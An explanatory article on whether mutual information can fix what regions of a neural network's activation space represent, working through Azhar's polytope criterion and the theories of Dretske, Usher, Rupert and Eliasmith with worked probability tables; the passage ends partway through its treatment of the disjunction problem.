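# Mutual information as a criterion for what regions of a neural network's activation space represent

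## Activation space, regions and measures of information

Mutual information, a quantity from the mathematical theory of communication, measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Some philosophers have proposed it as a criterion for what the inner states of an artificial neural network represent. In *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, Azhar (2014) proposed that a region of activation space, the space of these states, represents the class of inputs with which it shares the most mutual information. Other philosophers tie content to clusters of states, to a resemblance between the arrangement of the states and that of things in the world, or to the states' function. The dispute began over small networks that modelled human cognition, and researchers who try to explain the behaviour of much larger models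 now face the same question.

### A hidden layer with two units

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, with weighted connections between them. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) explains that each unit in the input layer takes a value that encodes part of the input. A unit in a later layer multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the correct ones.

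Suppose a network has a single hidden layer of two units. Any input, such as a photograph, gives the first unit a value h1 and the second a value h2. The pair (h1, h2) is the activation vector for that photograph, and it is a point on the plane whose axes are the values of the two units. This plane is the activation space. A layer of a thousand units has an activation space with a thousand dimensions. A region is any part of the space, however one draws its borders.

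The output layer supplies one way of drawing them. In an example that Townsend works through, the single output unit has weights of 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.3:

y = tanh(2h1 + 3h2 + 0.3)

The function tanh maps any number to a number between −1 and 1 with the same sign. A positive y stands for the first input class and a negative y for the second. An input with hidden activations (0.5, 0.2) gives a sum of 1.9 and an output of about 0.96, so the network puts it in the first class. An input with hidden activations (−0.5, −0.2) gives a sum of −1.3 and an output of about −0.86, so the network puts it in the second. The line 2h1 + 3h2 + 0.3 = 0 divides the plane into two decision regions, each a set of hidden activations that the output layer maps to one classification. Azhar calls such a region a polytope. A member of the first class can land on the second class's side of the line, in which case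 the network misclassifies it.

### Vehicle and content

In the claim that a region represents dogs, the region is the vehicle, the thing in the network that represents, and dogs are the content, what the vehicle represents. Similarly, the lines on a paper map are vehicles, and their content is the roads and rivers they stand for. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to researchers in AI interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, and lists regions of activation space among the candidate vehicles. It criticizes the field's usual word, "feature", for covering both vehicle and content. For example, a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on circuits in image classifiers describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but also refers to dog-related features such as heads, which are in the picture.

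Knowing which regions of activation space are vehicles of representation does not settle what any of them represents. A criterion of content must settle this while meeting two requirements. First, it must give each region one content. If region A represented dogs, mammals and furry things equally, there would be no fact about whether the network had made a mistake when a fox activated it. Second, it must allow for error. A region that represents dogs must still represent dogs when a wolf activates it, since otherwise the network would not be misrepresenting the wolf.

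### Entropy, mutual information and its parts

A small table illustrates the measures that follow. In this example, a network receives 100 equally likely photographs, 40 of dogs and 60 of wolves, and its activation space has two regions, A and B.

| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wolves | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The joint probability p(x,r) is the share of all inputs that belong to class x and land in region r. For dogs and region A it is 0.30. A conditional probability takes its share from a single row or column, and the direction matters. The posterior p(x|r) is the share of a region's inputs that belong to the class: of the 50 photographs in region A, 30 are of dogs, so p(dog|A) = 0.60. The likelihood p(r|x) is the share of the class that lands in the region: of the 40 dogs, 30 land in A, so p(A|dog) = 0.75. Bayes' rule links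 the two:

p(x|r) = p(r|x) p(x) / p(r)

Here Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.60. If dogs were less common among the network's inputs, the posterior would be lower even with the same likelihood.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard definition:

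H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. The two regions are equally likely, so H(R) is exactly 1 bit. The classes are slightly uneven, and H(X) is 0.971 bits. The joint entropy H(X,R) applies the same formula to the four cells of the table and comes to 1.846 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the class that remains, on average, once one knows the region:

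H(X|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(x|r) log₂ p(x|r)

Within region A the remaining uncertainty is 0.971 bits, and within region B it is 0.722. Each region receives half the inputs, so the average is 0.846 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;R) = H(X) − H(X|R) = 0.971 − 0.846 = 0.125 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the class reduces uncertainty about the region by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.875. It is zero when class and region are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Pohl and colleagues find the absolute figure of little use by itself, so they divide it by an entropy. Dividing by H(X) gives what they call sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about the class that the region removes, here about 13 per cent. Dividing by H(R) gives specificity, the share of the variation in the region that the class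 explains, here 12.5 per cent.

Before we know the region, the odds are 60 to 40 for a wolf. Inside region A, they are 60 to 40 for a dog. The entropy is the same in both cases, so by this measure region A removes no uncertainty, even though it reverses which class is more likely. This happens because entropy depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread, not on which class has the larger share.

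The philosopher Fred Dretske made a related objection to averages. Communication theory averages over all the signals that a source might send, while content belongs to single signals. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) wrote that one can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. The figure of 0.125 bits likewise describes the whole table and does not specify which class region A or region B represents.

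To get from the table to a single region, one can write mutual information as a sum with one term for each cell:

I(X;R) = Σ p(x,r) log₂ [ p(x,r) / (p(x) p(r)) ]

In the sum that defines mutual information, the logarithm in each term is the pointwise mutual information of one class x and one region r. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Multiplying it by the weight p(x,r) gives that pair's contribution to the sum.

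| Pair | p(x,r) | p(x)p(r) | Pointwise mutual information | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, A | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.585 | +0.175 |
| Wolves, A | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.585 | −0.117 |
| Dogs, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.000 | −0.100 |
| Wolves, B | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.415 | +0.166 |

The four contributions add up to the mutual information of 0.125 bits, apart from rounding. Individual contributions can be negative, but their sum cannot. Both measures and the posterior pair A with dogs and B with wolves. The weight favours pairs that occur often, so the two measures can give different pairings when some classes are rare.

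The literature uses these names inconsistently. In the definition that Townsend reproduces from Azhar, "point-wise mutual information" means the weighted term, the contribution. In statistics and language processing, it means the logarithm alone, which Robert Fano introduced in 1961 under the name "mutual information". Marius Usher, whose theory of content Azhar drew on, also wrote the logarithm alone as "MI", as a footnote in Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, shows. Two authors who assign content by "highest mutual information" can therefore be using different calculations.

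All of these quantities also depend on which variables enter the table. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how a brain represents the ripeness of apples, with a variety in which the ripe ones tend to be red. A neural response that tracks only colour will then share information with ripeness. The remedy is conditional mutual information, the information that two variables share once the value of a third is known:

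I(X;R|N) = H(X|N) − H(X|R,N)

If N is colour, the conditional mutual information between the colour-tracking response and ripeness is zero, because the response carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour. An experimenter who had not recorded colour could not discover this. The same problem may arise in a network that distinguishes dogs from wolves if most of the wolves in its images stand in snow, since its responses may track the snow rather than the animal.

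### Information along a chain of layers

In a network each layer computes its values from the layer before, and this limits what the later layers can carry. The data processing inequality, in the form that Pohl and colleagues give it, is that along a causal chain mutual information can stay the same or fall but cannot rise. If the class X affects a second hidden layer H2 only by way of the first, H1, then

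I(X;H2) ≤ I(X;H1)

A later layer cannot gain information about the class that the earlier layer lacks. (Where some connections skip a layer, the chain has to include everything that the later layer receives.)

The inequality also applies to regions, because the activation vector determines the region, and recording only the region discards the vector's other information. Suppose region A in the table has two parts, one with 25 dogs and 5 wolves and the other with 5 dogs and 15 wolves. Keeping the parts separate gives three regions, which have 0.253 bits of mutual information with the class. Merging the two parts into A reduces this to 0.125 bits. Low mutual information for a set of regions may therefore result from the choice of borders, even when the layer itself carries much more information about the class.

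It also follows that the raw input carries at least as much information about the class as any hidden layer does. A theorist who claims that a late layer represents dogs and the pixels do not must therefore appeal to something other than the total amount of information. Pohl and colleagues describe a parallel case in the visual system. A sophisticated decoder can already recover an object's category from early visual areas, but in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage, the responses of neural populations are highly specific to category and stay constant when the object turns. The later stage has no more information about category than the earlier ones, but that information is less entangled with everything else.

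### Dretske's condition and the problem of error

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) contains the best-known attempt to get from quantities of information to the content of a single signal. Dretske defines a signal r as carrying the information that s is F when the conditional probability that s is F is 1 given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes it certain that there is some.

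Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty, though the requirement looks too strict. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G. It would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but might not carry the information that s is both, because the probability of the conjunction can be as low as 0.82. Second, information should survive perfect copying, so if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. If each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability across the chain can fall below 0.9 even though each link meets the threshold. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no principled lower threshold at which such a person would know.

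Dretske knew that few signals in nature make anything certain if every conceivable mishap counts. He therefore held the conditions of the channel fixed, so that the calculation ignores the chance of, for example, a gauge's spring suddenly giving way. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's précis, Suppes still objected mainly to the requirement of probability 1, but he thought Dretske's general plan could survive without it.

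If Dretske's condition is the criterion of content, a region cannot misrepresent. For region A to represent dogs, p(dog|A) would have to be 1. A would misrepresent if an input that is not a dog activated it, but if such inputs occur with any probability, p(dog|A) is below 1 and A does not have the content "dog". In the table the posterior is 0.60, so the 20 wolves in A prevent it from having that content and do not count as errors about dogs. Retraining the network until no wolf ever lands in A would give A the content, but A could then never be wrong. Dretske accepted this consequence for information, holding that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs and a network's classifications can be false, so a theory of representation has to allow for error.

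The same table leads to the disjunction problem. If the inputs also include photographs of cats, all of which land in a third region, activation of A makes it certain that the input is a dog or a wolf, which was not certain beforehand. So A meets Dretske's condition for carrying the information "dog or wolf", and on that reading it is not in error when a wolf activates it. The same reasoning applies to any state, because whatever else causes the state can be added to the disjunction, and each apparent error then counts as a correct representation of a wider class. Theorists therefore need some reason for saying that a state which wolves also cause means "dog" and not "dog or wolf". Even a region that only dogs activate would have many contents under Dretske's condition, where a criterion should give one. He allowed that a signal which carries the information that something is a square also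 carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square.

In Dretske's account of belief, a neural structure gets its meaning from the information it came to carry during learning. A child who has learned to pick out birds and then calls an aeroplane a bird produces a new, false instance of a structure that developed to carry information about birds. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that this proposal still faces daunting problems, including that the original difficulties seem to come back within the learning period.

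The other option is to drop the requirement of certainty. Artiga and Sebastián point out that error is possible if a theory allows a state to represent S when S is false, and any theory that accepts a conditional probability below 1 allows this in at least some cases. Region A could then represent dogs with a posterior of 0.60, and the 20 wolves in it would be errors. But this approach allows too many candidates for what a state represents. If a state represented everything whose probability it raised, activity in the eye's light receptors would represent not only that photons are arriving, but also that the sun is shining, the animal is awake and the shops are opening. A probabilistic theory of content therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates.

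## Content as the strongest statistical dependence

A state may raise the probability of many things, but it usually raises the probability of one of them the most. Several philosophers use this to choose among the candidates, proposing that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on. Marius Usher's version, in *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001), measures dependence by mutual information. In his theory, a concept represents the class of objects that is its most likely cause according to mutual information, rather than whatever caused it on a particular occasion.

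### Usher's two conditions

Let Ri be one of several internal states and Si one of several classes of object. As Artiga and Sebastián summarize the theory, Ri represents Si if and only if two inequalities hold:

P(Ri|Si) > P(Ri|Sj) for every rival class Sj

P(Si|Ri) > P(Si|Rj) for every rival state Rj

The upper inequality, the rival-causes condition, means that objects in Si make Ri more probable than objects in any other class do. The lower one, the rival-states condition, means that Ri makes the presence of an object in Si more probable than any other state does.

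Both come from comparisons of what Usher calls mutual information, which is the pointwise measure. Bayes' rule gives two equivalent ways to write it:

log [P(R|S) / P(R)] = log [P(S|R) / P(S)]

For a given state, P(R) is the same for every class, and a logarithm rises with its argument, so the left-hand form shows that the class with the highest P(R|S) shares the most information with that state. For a given class, P(S) is fixed, so the right-hand form shows that the state with the highest P(S|R) shares the most information with that class. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, warns against swapping these two conditional probabilities.

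Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the conditions with two populations of neurons. DOG responds mainly to dogs but sometimes to wolves, and MAMMAL responds to all kinds of mammals. Suppose the animal that has these neurons meets 100 other animals, with the following results.

| Class | Number | Activate DOG | Activate MAMMAL | Pointwise information with DOG (bits) | Pointwise information with MAMMAL (bits) |
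|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 20 | 16 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| Wolves | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Cats | 30 | 0 | 27 | −∞ | 0.68 |
| Birds | 40 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The rival-causes condition compares the information values within a column, and the rival-states condition compares them within a row. The value for dogs and DOG is the highest in both its column and its row, so DOG represents dogs.

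Without the rival-states condition, MAMMAL as well as DOG would represent dogs, because dogs always activate MAMMAL, while wolves and cats activate it 90 per cent of the time. The condition prevents this because a dog is present in 80 per cent of the cases where DOG is active but in only 36 per cent of those where MAMMAL is. Without the rival-causes condition, DOG would also represent wolves, because the network has no wolf detector and a wolf is more probable when DOG is active (20 per cent) than when MAMMAL is (16 per cent). The condition prevents this because wolves activate DOG only 40 per cent of the time, while dogs activate it 80 per cent of the time.

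The same comparison deals with the disjunction problem. Dogs and wolves together activate DOG in 20 of 30 cases (67 per cent), a lower rate than for dogs alone. The rate for a disjunction cannot exceed the highest rate among its parts, because it is a weighted average of their rates.

The same is true of any class that contains narrower classes. Mammals as a whole activate MAMMAL 93 per cent of the time, again less often than dogs alone do. If dogs count as a rival class, MAMMAL does not represent mammals, and it does not represent dogs either, because DOG is the better sign of a dog. The theory needs to restrict the rivals, for instance to classes that do not overlap, to give MAMMAL the expected content. Usher's later wording compares a kind only with others "known by the network", but these presumably include dogs if the network has a dog detector.

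### Error without certainty

In the earlier example of 100 photographs, dogs are more likely than wolves to activate region A (0.75 against 0.33), and a dog is more probable given A than given B (0.60 against 0.20). A therefore meets both of Usher's conditions for representing dogs, and its activations by wolves are errors. Dretske required certainty, but Usher requires only that the first probability in each comparison be higher, which is possible even when other things also activate the region. He regards such errors as normal in a noisy system and sees no need to explain them as malfunctions.

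The theory can allow for states that are wrong most of the time. Usher's example is a vulnerable animal that gives many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 noises it hears come from a predator, and that its alarm state follows 95 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It will then have 19 true alarms and 196 false ones, so more than nine in ten are mistaken. But a predator is far more likely to trigger the alarm than a harmless noise, so the state represents danger. The phrase "likeliest cause" is misleading here, since the most likely cause of any particular alarm is a harmless noise. Artiga and Sebastián accept that the theory permits occasional error and some kinds of frequent error, but object that it fails when a harmless mimic triggers the state at least as reliably as the real danger does.

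Usher also argues that current statistics are a better guide to content than a state's history. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort them by a different property. As Usher describes the results, some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals instead. He holds that these cells now represent long-legged animals, although they had a longer history with cats. A defender of the historical view could reply that only the most recent training counts. Usher answers that this reply already relies on performance, because the recent training is favoured on the grounds that the cell now responds more vigorously to the new category.

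### Rupert's version for natural kinds

An earlier theory, from Rupert's *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), compares causes but not rival states. On this theory, a term in a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols, refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The theory covers only simple terms for natural kinds, and only those whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions.

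Rupert measures efficiency by a success rate. A kind's success rate for a mental term is the number of occasions on which its members caused the thinker to use that term, divided by the number on which they caused the thinker to use any mental term. If horses have prompted some mental term on 100 occasions, and the term was "horse" on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for "horse" is 0.45. Horses that the thinker never notices do not lower this rate, so it differs slightly from the probability of the term given a horse.

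The success rate also differs from the share of a term's uses that its referent causes. Rupert supposes that horses might cause only 5 per cent of his "horse" thoughts, while conversation or other thoughts cause the rest. The success rate of horses could still be above 99 per cent, because when he responds to a horse he almost always thinks "horse". A cow on a dark night may cause the same thought, but cows usually cause other thoughts, so their success rate is low and the thought is a mistake.

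Rupert's theory has no rival-states condition, so two terms can refer to the same kind. Usher's strict inequalities rule this out. The drawback of omitting the condition is that a term that responds to all mammals, but most reliably to dogs, would refer to dogs even if the thinker had a much better dog term. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds reduces the number of candidate referents and excludes artificial disjunctions such as "horse or cow on a dark night", but it also excludes many of the classes that artificial networks learn, such as handwritten digits.

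### Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis

*How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) developed a similar idea for populations of neurons. According to Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis, the content of neural responses depends on the set of causes with which the responses have the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. Usher's conditions match a single state with a class, whereas Eliasmith considers the whole range of a neuron's responses, because neurons respond in degrees and, in his view, do not simply detect whether something is present. The relevant quantity is then the mutual information between two variables, averaged over their values.

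The hypothesis refers to causes because statistical dependence alone is too common. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and categories*, gives the example of a clock in Ottawa that strikes twelve when he goes to lunch in Montreal. The two events are correlated, but neither causes the other. Eliasmith takes causation to be a transfer of energy, as when the level of petrol in a tank moves the needle of a gauge.

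This clause does not exclude causes inside the head. A neuron probably depends more on the neurons that feed into it than on anything in the outside world. If the outside world affects a late neuron only through an earlier layer, then by the data processing inequality that layer shares at least as much information with the neuron as any outside object does. Eliasmith's final version of the hypothesis therefore excludes everything inside the nervous system. He calls the remaining external thing the "referent" and reserves "content" for the properties that the neurons represent it as having. Artiga and Sebastián point out that his "referent" is what they call representational content.

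The light that travels from a dog to the eye is harder to exclude, since it is outside the nervous system. Eliasmith replies that no particular photon matters much to the neural response, which continues after the photon is gone. He gives three reasons to prefer the dog to the whole set of photons that have bounced off dogs: the dog is a simpler referent, dogs are also heard, smelled and touched, and the system goes on to ascribe properties, such as being vicious, that make sense only for dogs. The appeals to simplicity and to later use go beyond statistical dependence. The point about the other senses does not apply to a network that receives only images, and the pixels share at least as much information with its hidden layers as the dog does.

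Eliasmith explains error by comparing what a vehicle depends on most over all stimulus conditions with what it depends on most in particular conditions. Over all conditions, a "dog" vehicle depends most on dogs. On one dark evening it may depend most on a cat, and the animal then misrepresents the cat as a dog. A critic might suggest that the vehicle really represents "dogs or this cat". Eliasmith answers that, over all conditions, the statistical dependence between this cat and the "cat" vehicle is stronger. If the critic narrows the disjunction to "dogs or this cat in these conditions", he replies that one cannot test it over all conditions, because it specifies its own. The first reply works only if the animal has a "cat" vehicle, and both require a way to distinguish a change of conditions from a change of object. Eliasmith suggests defining conditions by physical variables such as distance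 and illumination, and otherwise leaves the definition to the sciences that use the term.

### The observer's and the animal's perspective

Eliasmith arrived at his hypothesis partly by criticizing how neuroscientists study representation. An experimenter usually presents known stimuli and records the responses, which yields P(r|s), the probability of a response given a stimulus. Eliasmith calls this the observer's perspective. An animal has only its own neurons' responses and must work out what is in front of it, so it needs P(s|r), the probability of a stimulus given a response.

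Eliasmith's main example is H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek recorded from H1 in a tethered fly and estimated how often each velocity occurred together with each number of spikes, the neuron's electrical pulses. The graph of the average number of spikes for each velocity was strongly curved and S-shaped, but the graph of the average velocity for each number of spikes, calculated from the same data, was close to a straight line. Eliasmith concludes that the relation between neuron and stimulus can look much simpler from the animal's perspective, which starts from the spikes.

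He admits that he overstates the contrast, since Bayes' rule converts either probability into the other. But the conversion requires the frequency of each stimulus, which an experimenter who shows whatever is convenient may get wrong. The joint distribution of stimuli and responses contains everything needed for both perspectives and for calculating mutual information.

Artiga and Sebastián match Eliasmith's two perspectives with Usher's two conditions because the same conditional probabilities appear in both, but the comparisons differ. An animal with a given response needs to know which of several stimuli is most probable, whereas Usher's rival-states condition compares several responses to find which one makes a given stimulus most probable. In the false-alarm example, the most probable stimulus given the alarm is a harmless noise, but Usher's theory gives the alarm the content "danger".

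### What neuroscientists already do

Supporters of these theories claim that neuroscientists already assign content in a similar way. Hubel and Wiesel showed cats bars of light while recording from cells in their visual cortex, and found cells that responded selectively to bars of a certain orientation. Artiga and Sebastián note that many researchers have followed this method and take an early visual neuron to represent the stimulus most likely to produce a strong response. This criterion corresponds to Usher's rival-causes condition, and it takes the observer's perspective, which Eliasmith considers incomplete.

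Neuroscientists' practice also helps Usher answer the objection that nobody could count all the possible situations in which a state might occur. He replies that one needs to know only which candidate has the strongest statistical dependence with the state. Neuroscientists test in a neutral setting and assume that situations favouring one candidate balance those favouring another.

In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) makes the most detailed case that a theory he calls maxMI is implicit in neuroscience. On this theory, the content of a representation is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, out of a limited set of candidates. He argues that researchers look for the stimulus most closely related to a response, whereas if they cared only whether a stimulus raised the probability of the response, any reliable increase would satisfy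 them.

The spike-triggered average is a common way to estimate what a neuron responds to. Researchers show the neuron many random images, keep those that made it fire, and average them pixel by pixel. Heemskerk, relying on a textbook by Stone, argues that when the stimuli follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), this average also identifies the stimulus that has maximal mutual information with the response. Natural images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the average can be biased when they are used. Maximally informative dimensions, a method Sharpee and colleagues introduced in 2004, avoids this problem by searching directly for the few stimulus features that have the most mutual information with the response.

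Heemskerk adds a third method, conditional mutual information. If a neuron's response has no remaining information about any other candidate once one knows feature Z, then no other candidate can share more information with the response than Z does. (The reverse does not hold: Z can share the most information while another feature still adds some.)

These methods support the claim that neuroscientists treat strong statistical dependence as evidence of what a neuron represents, but it does not follow that the dependence is what makes the neuron represent it. A researcher could use a spike-triggered average to predict when a cell will fire without taking a view on what the cell represents. Artiga and Sebastián allow that the theories may describe scientific practice well and still fail as accounts of representation.

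MaxMI depends on function as well as statistics. Heemskerk observes that colours, lines and shapes can be combined into a potentially infinite number of candidate items, so the search for the maximum needs a limit. He limits it by function, meaning the contribution that part of a system makes to some capacity of the whole, such as recognizing faces. Even within that limit, the item with the highest mutual information may not be the one first expected. For example, a cell that seems to respond only to faces may turn out to respond to a specific set of shape features, which could in principle appear on other objects.

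## Azhar's criterion for regions of a hidden layer

Usher's conditions apply to any set of internal states, but they do not specify which parts of an artificial network count as states. Azhar specified them for feedforward networks, in which activity passes only from the input towards the output. In his proposal, the states that represent are the decision regions of the hidden layer, which he calls polytopes. Each region represents the input class that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and regions. He wrote the paper in 2014, and *Philosophical Psychology* published it in 2016.

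To apply the criterion, one divides activation space into regions using the output weights, counts how many inputs of each class land in each region, and compares the contributions.

### From output weights to regions

Townsend sets out the method with the two-unit network described earlier, which follows Azhar's own example. The network assigns an input to the first class, x1, if its output y is above a threshold T1, and to the second, x2, if y is below a threshold T2. (The inequality signs in Townsend's printed equations point the other way, which contradicts his description in words.)

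With the same output weights (2 and 3) and bias (0.3) as before, and both thresholds at 0, the boundary is the line

h2 = −0.1 − (2/3)h1

If the hidden units also use tanh, their values lie between −1 and 1, and the activation space is a square. The line runs from (−1, 0.57) on the left edge, through (0, −0.1) just below the centre, to (1, −0.77) on the right edge. The network assigns every point above the line to x1 and every point below it to x2. Both regions are four-sided figures. A flat-sided figure in any number of dimensions is called a polytope. With three hidden units, the boundary would be a plane cutting through a cube.

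The upper region's area, 55 per cent of the square, does not affect its content. The criterion counts only the inputs that land in a region, so a small region that receives many inputs matters more than a large one that receives few.

When the two thresholds differ, the network leaves some inputs unclassified. If T1 is 0.5 and T2 is −0.5, the output exceeds T1 when the weighted sum exceeds about 0.55, and it falls below T2 when the sum falls below about −0.55. The boundary then becomes two parallel lines about 0.3 units apart, and the network assigns inputs between them to neither class.

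In a network with several output units, each unit has its own boundary, so the regions of different units overlap. The overlaps are also polytopes. Three lines can divide a plane into up to seven regions, so even a small network can have more regions than output units.

The idea of matching regions of hidden space to outputs predates Azhar's paper. Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, credit Elman (1989) with the idea that each region corresponds to a class of equivalent outputs. They extended the analysis to networks that had to bind features together in a visual scene, a task that needs a different state for every valid combination of features. These networks represented conjunctions as intersections of regions. For example, if one region represented red and another represented square, the hidden state for a red square would lie where the two overlap.

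### Assigning a class to each region

Azhar determines what a region represents from the inputs that land in it, not from the network's output. Using the output would mean that the region the network labels x1 simply represents x1. Townsend presents Azhar's approach as a way to cover networks whose regions do not separate the classes cleanly, for instance because no straight boundary could do so.

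The method assumes at least as many regions as classes. A region's content comes from the class xn that contributes most to it, where a class's contribution is its pointwise mutual information with the region multiplied by their joint probability. Azhar states the content as "input class xn obtained in the network", meaning that an input of that class has occurred. This can be true or false of the input the network is processing, so a region can misrepresent a particular input.

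The comparison holds the region fixed and varies the class. Usher also compared rival states, but the rule as Townsend gives it has no such condition, so two regions can represent the same class. If there are more regions than classes and every region represents a class, at least two regions must represent the same one.

The rule almost always gives an answer, as one can see by adding up the contributions C(x,r) that all the classes x make to a single region r:

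Σ C(x,r) = p(r) Σ p(x|r) log₂ [ p(x|r) / p(x) ]

The sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the mix of classes inside the region with the mix among all inputs. The sum is zero if the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise, so when they differ, at least one class makes a positive contribution. A class with no members in the region contributes zero, so its contribution cannot be the largest in that case.

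### Ten inputs, one of them misclassified

Azhar's worked example is a hypothetical network that receives ten inputs. In his diagram, red triangles mark the hidden activations of inputs from x1, and green circles mark those from x2. The region the network assigns to x1 is grey, and the other is white. One circle lies in the grey region, so the network misclassifies that input.

Suppose five of the inputs belong to each class. The grey region then contains five triangles and one circle, and the white region contains four circles.

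| Pair | Inputs | p(x,r) | p(x)p(r) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, grey | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.368 |
| x2, grey | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.158 |
| x1, white | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| x2, white | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.400 |

For the third pair, the logarithm is minus infinity, but by convention its product with a probability of zero is zero. The contributions add up to 0.610 bits, compared with 1 bit for a network with no errors. Triangles make the largest contribution in the grey region and circles in the white region, so the grey region represents x1 and the white region represents x2, as Azhar also concludes.

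The result also holds when the classes are uneven in size. If one to eight of the ten inputs are triangles, and one circle is still on the wrong side, the triangles' contribution to the grey region is positive and the circle's is negative. With a single triangle, the grey region contains one member of each class. The triangle makes up half of the region but only a tenth of all the inputs, while the circle makes up the other half even though nine tenths of the inputs are circles.

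Azhar also applied the method to three sets of trained networks with varying architectures. Townsend reports that it assigned contents robustly both in networks whose regions separated the classes neatly and in networks that misclassified some inputs. This shows that the method does not require perfect classification, but it is weaker evidence that the contents are correct, because the rule gives a content to any region whose mix of classes differs from the overall mix. The method would therefore assign contents in almost any trained network, since a network whose decision regions all had the overall mix would have learned nothing about the classes.

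### Misclassification and misrepresentation

The grey region's content depends on the whole pattern of inputs, not on the one that activates it on a given occasion. So when the stray circle activates it, the region still has the content that an input from x1 has occurred, and that content is false. Dretske's requirement of certainty did not allow false content.

With two classes, a region represents whichever class makes up a larger share of the region than of all inputs. The logarithm in that class's contribution is positive, and the other class's cannot be, because the other class must make up a smaller share of the region than of all inputs. In the example with five inputs of each class, the grey region can tolerate four errors. If four of the five circles landed in it, it would still represent x1, since triangles would make up 56 per cent of the region and 50 per cent of the inputs. If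 the fifth circle landed there too, the region would contain every input, all the contributions would be zero, and the region would represent neither class under the rule.

The class that a region represents need not be the majority of the inputs that activate it. Suppose a network receives 10 dogs and 90 wolves, and 9 of the dogs and 18 of the wolves activate one of its regions. Dogs make up a third of the region's inputs but only a tenth of all inputs, so they contribute +0.156 bits, while wolves contribute −0.078. The region therefore represents dogs, although two-thirds of the inputs that activate it are wolves. Azhar's criterion thus allows a state to be wrong most of the time, as Usher's theory does for the nervous animal with many false alarms.

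Misclassification and misrepresentation differ slightly on this account. A network misclassifies an input when its output label differs from the input's true class. A region misrepresents an input when the content the criterion assigns to the region is false of that input. The two usually occur together, because training tends to make each label match the class that dominates its region. But if an engineer swaps the names of the two outputs in a network that makes no errors, the network will misclassify every input. The inputs in each region stay the same, so each region still represents the same class and misrepresents nothing.

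A defender can reply that the engineer has changed only the names and left the network's inner states unchanged. That reply is less convincing if the outputs control something. If a robot approaches whatever the network labels a dog and runs from whatever it labels a wolf, the swap makes the robot approach every wolf. One might then say that the region wolves activate now falsely represents that a dog is present. The criterion can't support this conclusion because it doesn't depend on what the outputs do.

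### The disjunction problem

Azhar also claims to have a new solution to the disjunction problem. He says it depends on the precise nature of his causal-informational framework, in which a state's content depends on its causes and on the information it carries about them. The definitions that Townsend reproduces suggest how such a solution could work.

In those definitions, the candidates for a region's content are the values of a single variable, the input class. Every input has exactly one value, so the values cannot overlap. The disjunction "x1 or x2" overlaps with both x1 and x2, so it cannot be a candidate alongside them. This restriction exists because adding overlapping classes would count some inputs twice, and the contributions would no longer add up to the mutual information. It would then make no sense to ask which class contributes most to the total.

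A critic could start again with a different list, in which a single class replaces x1 and x2. In the ten-input example this gains nothing. The merged class contains every input, so its probability is 1, and its contribution to the grey region is

0.6 × log₂ [ 0.6 / (1 × 0.6) ] = 0

Activation of the grey region is no evidence that the input belongs to x1 or x2, because that was certain already.

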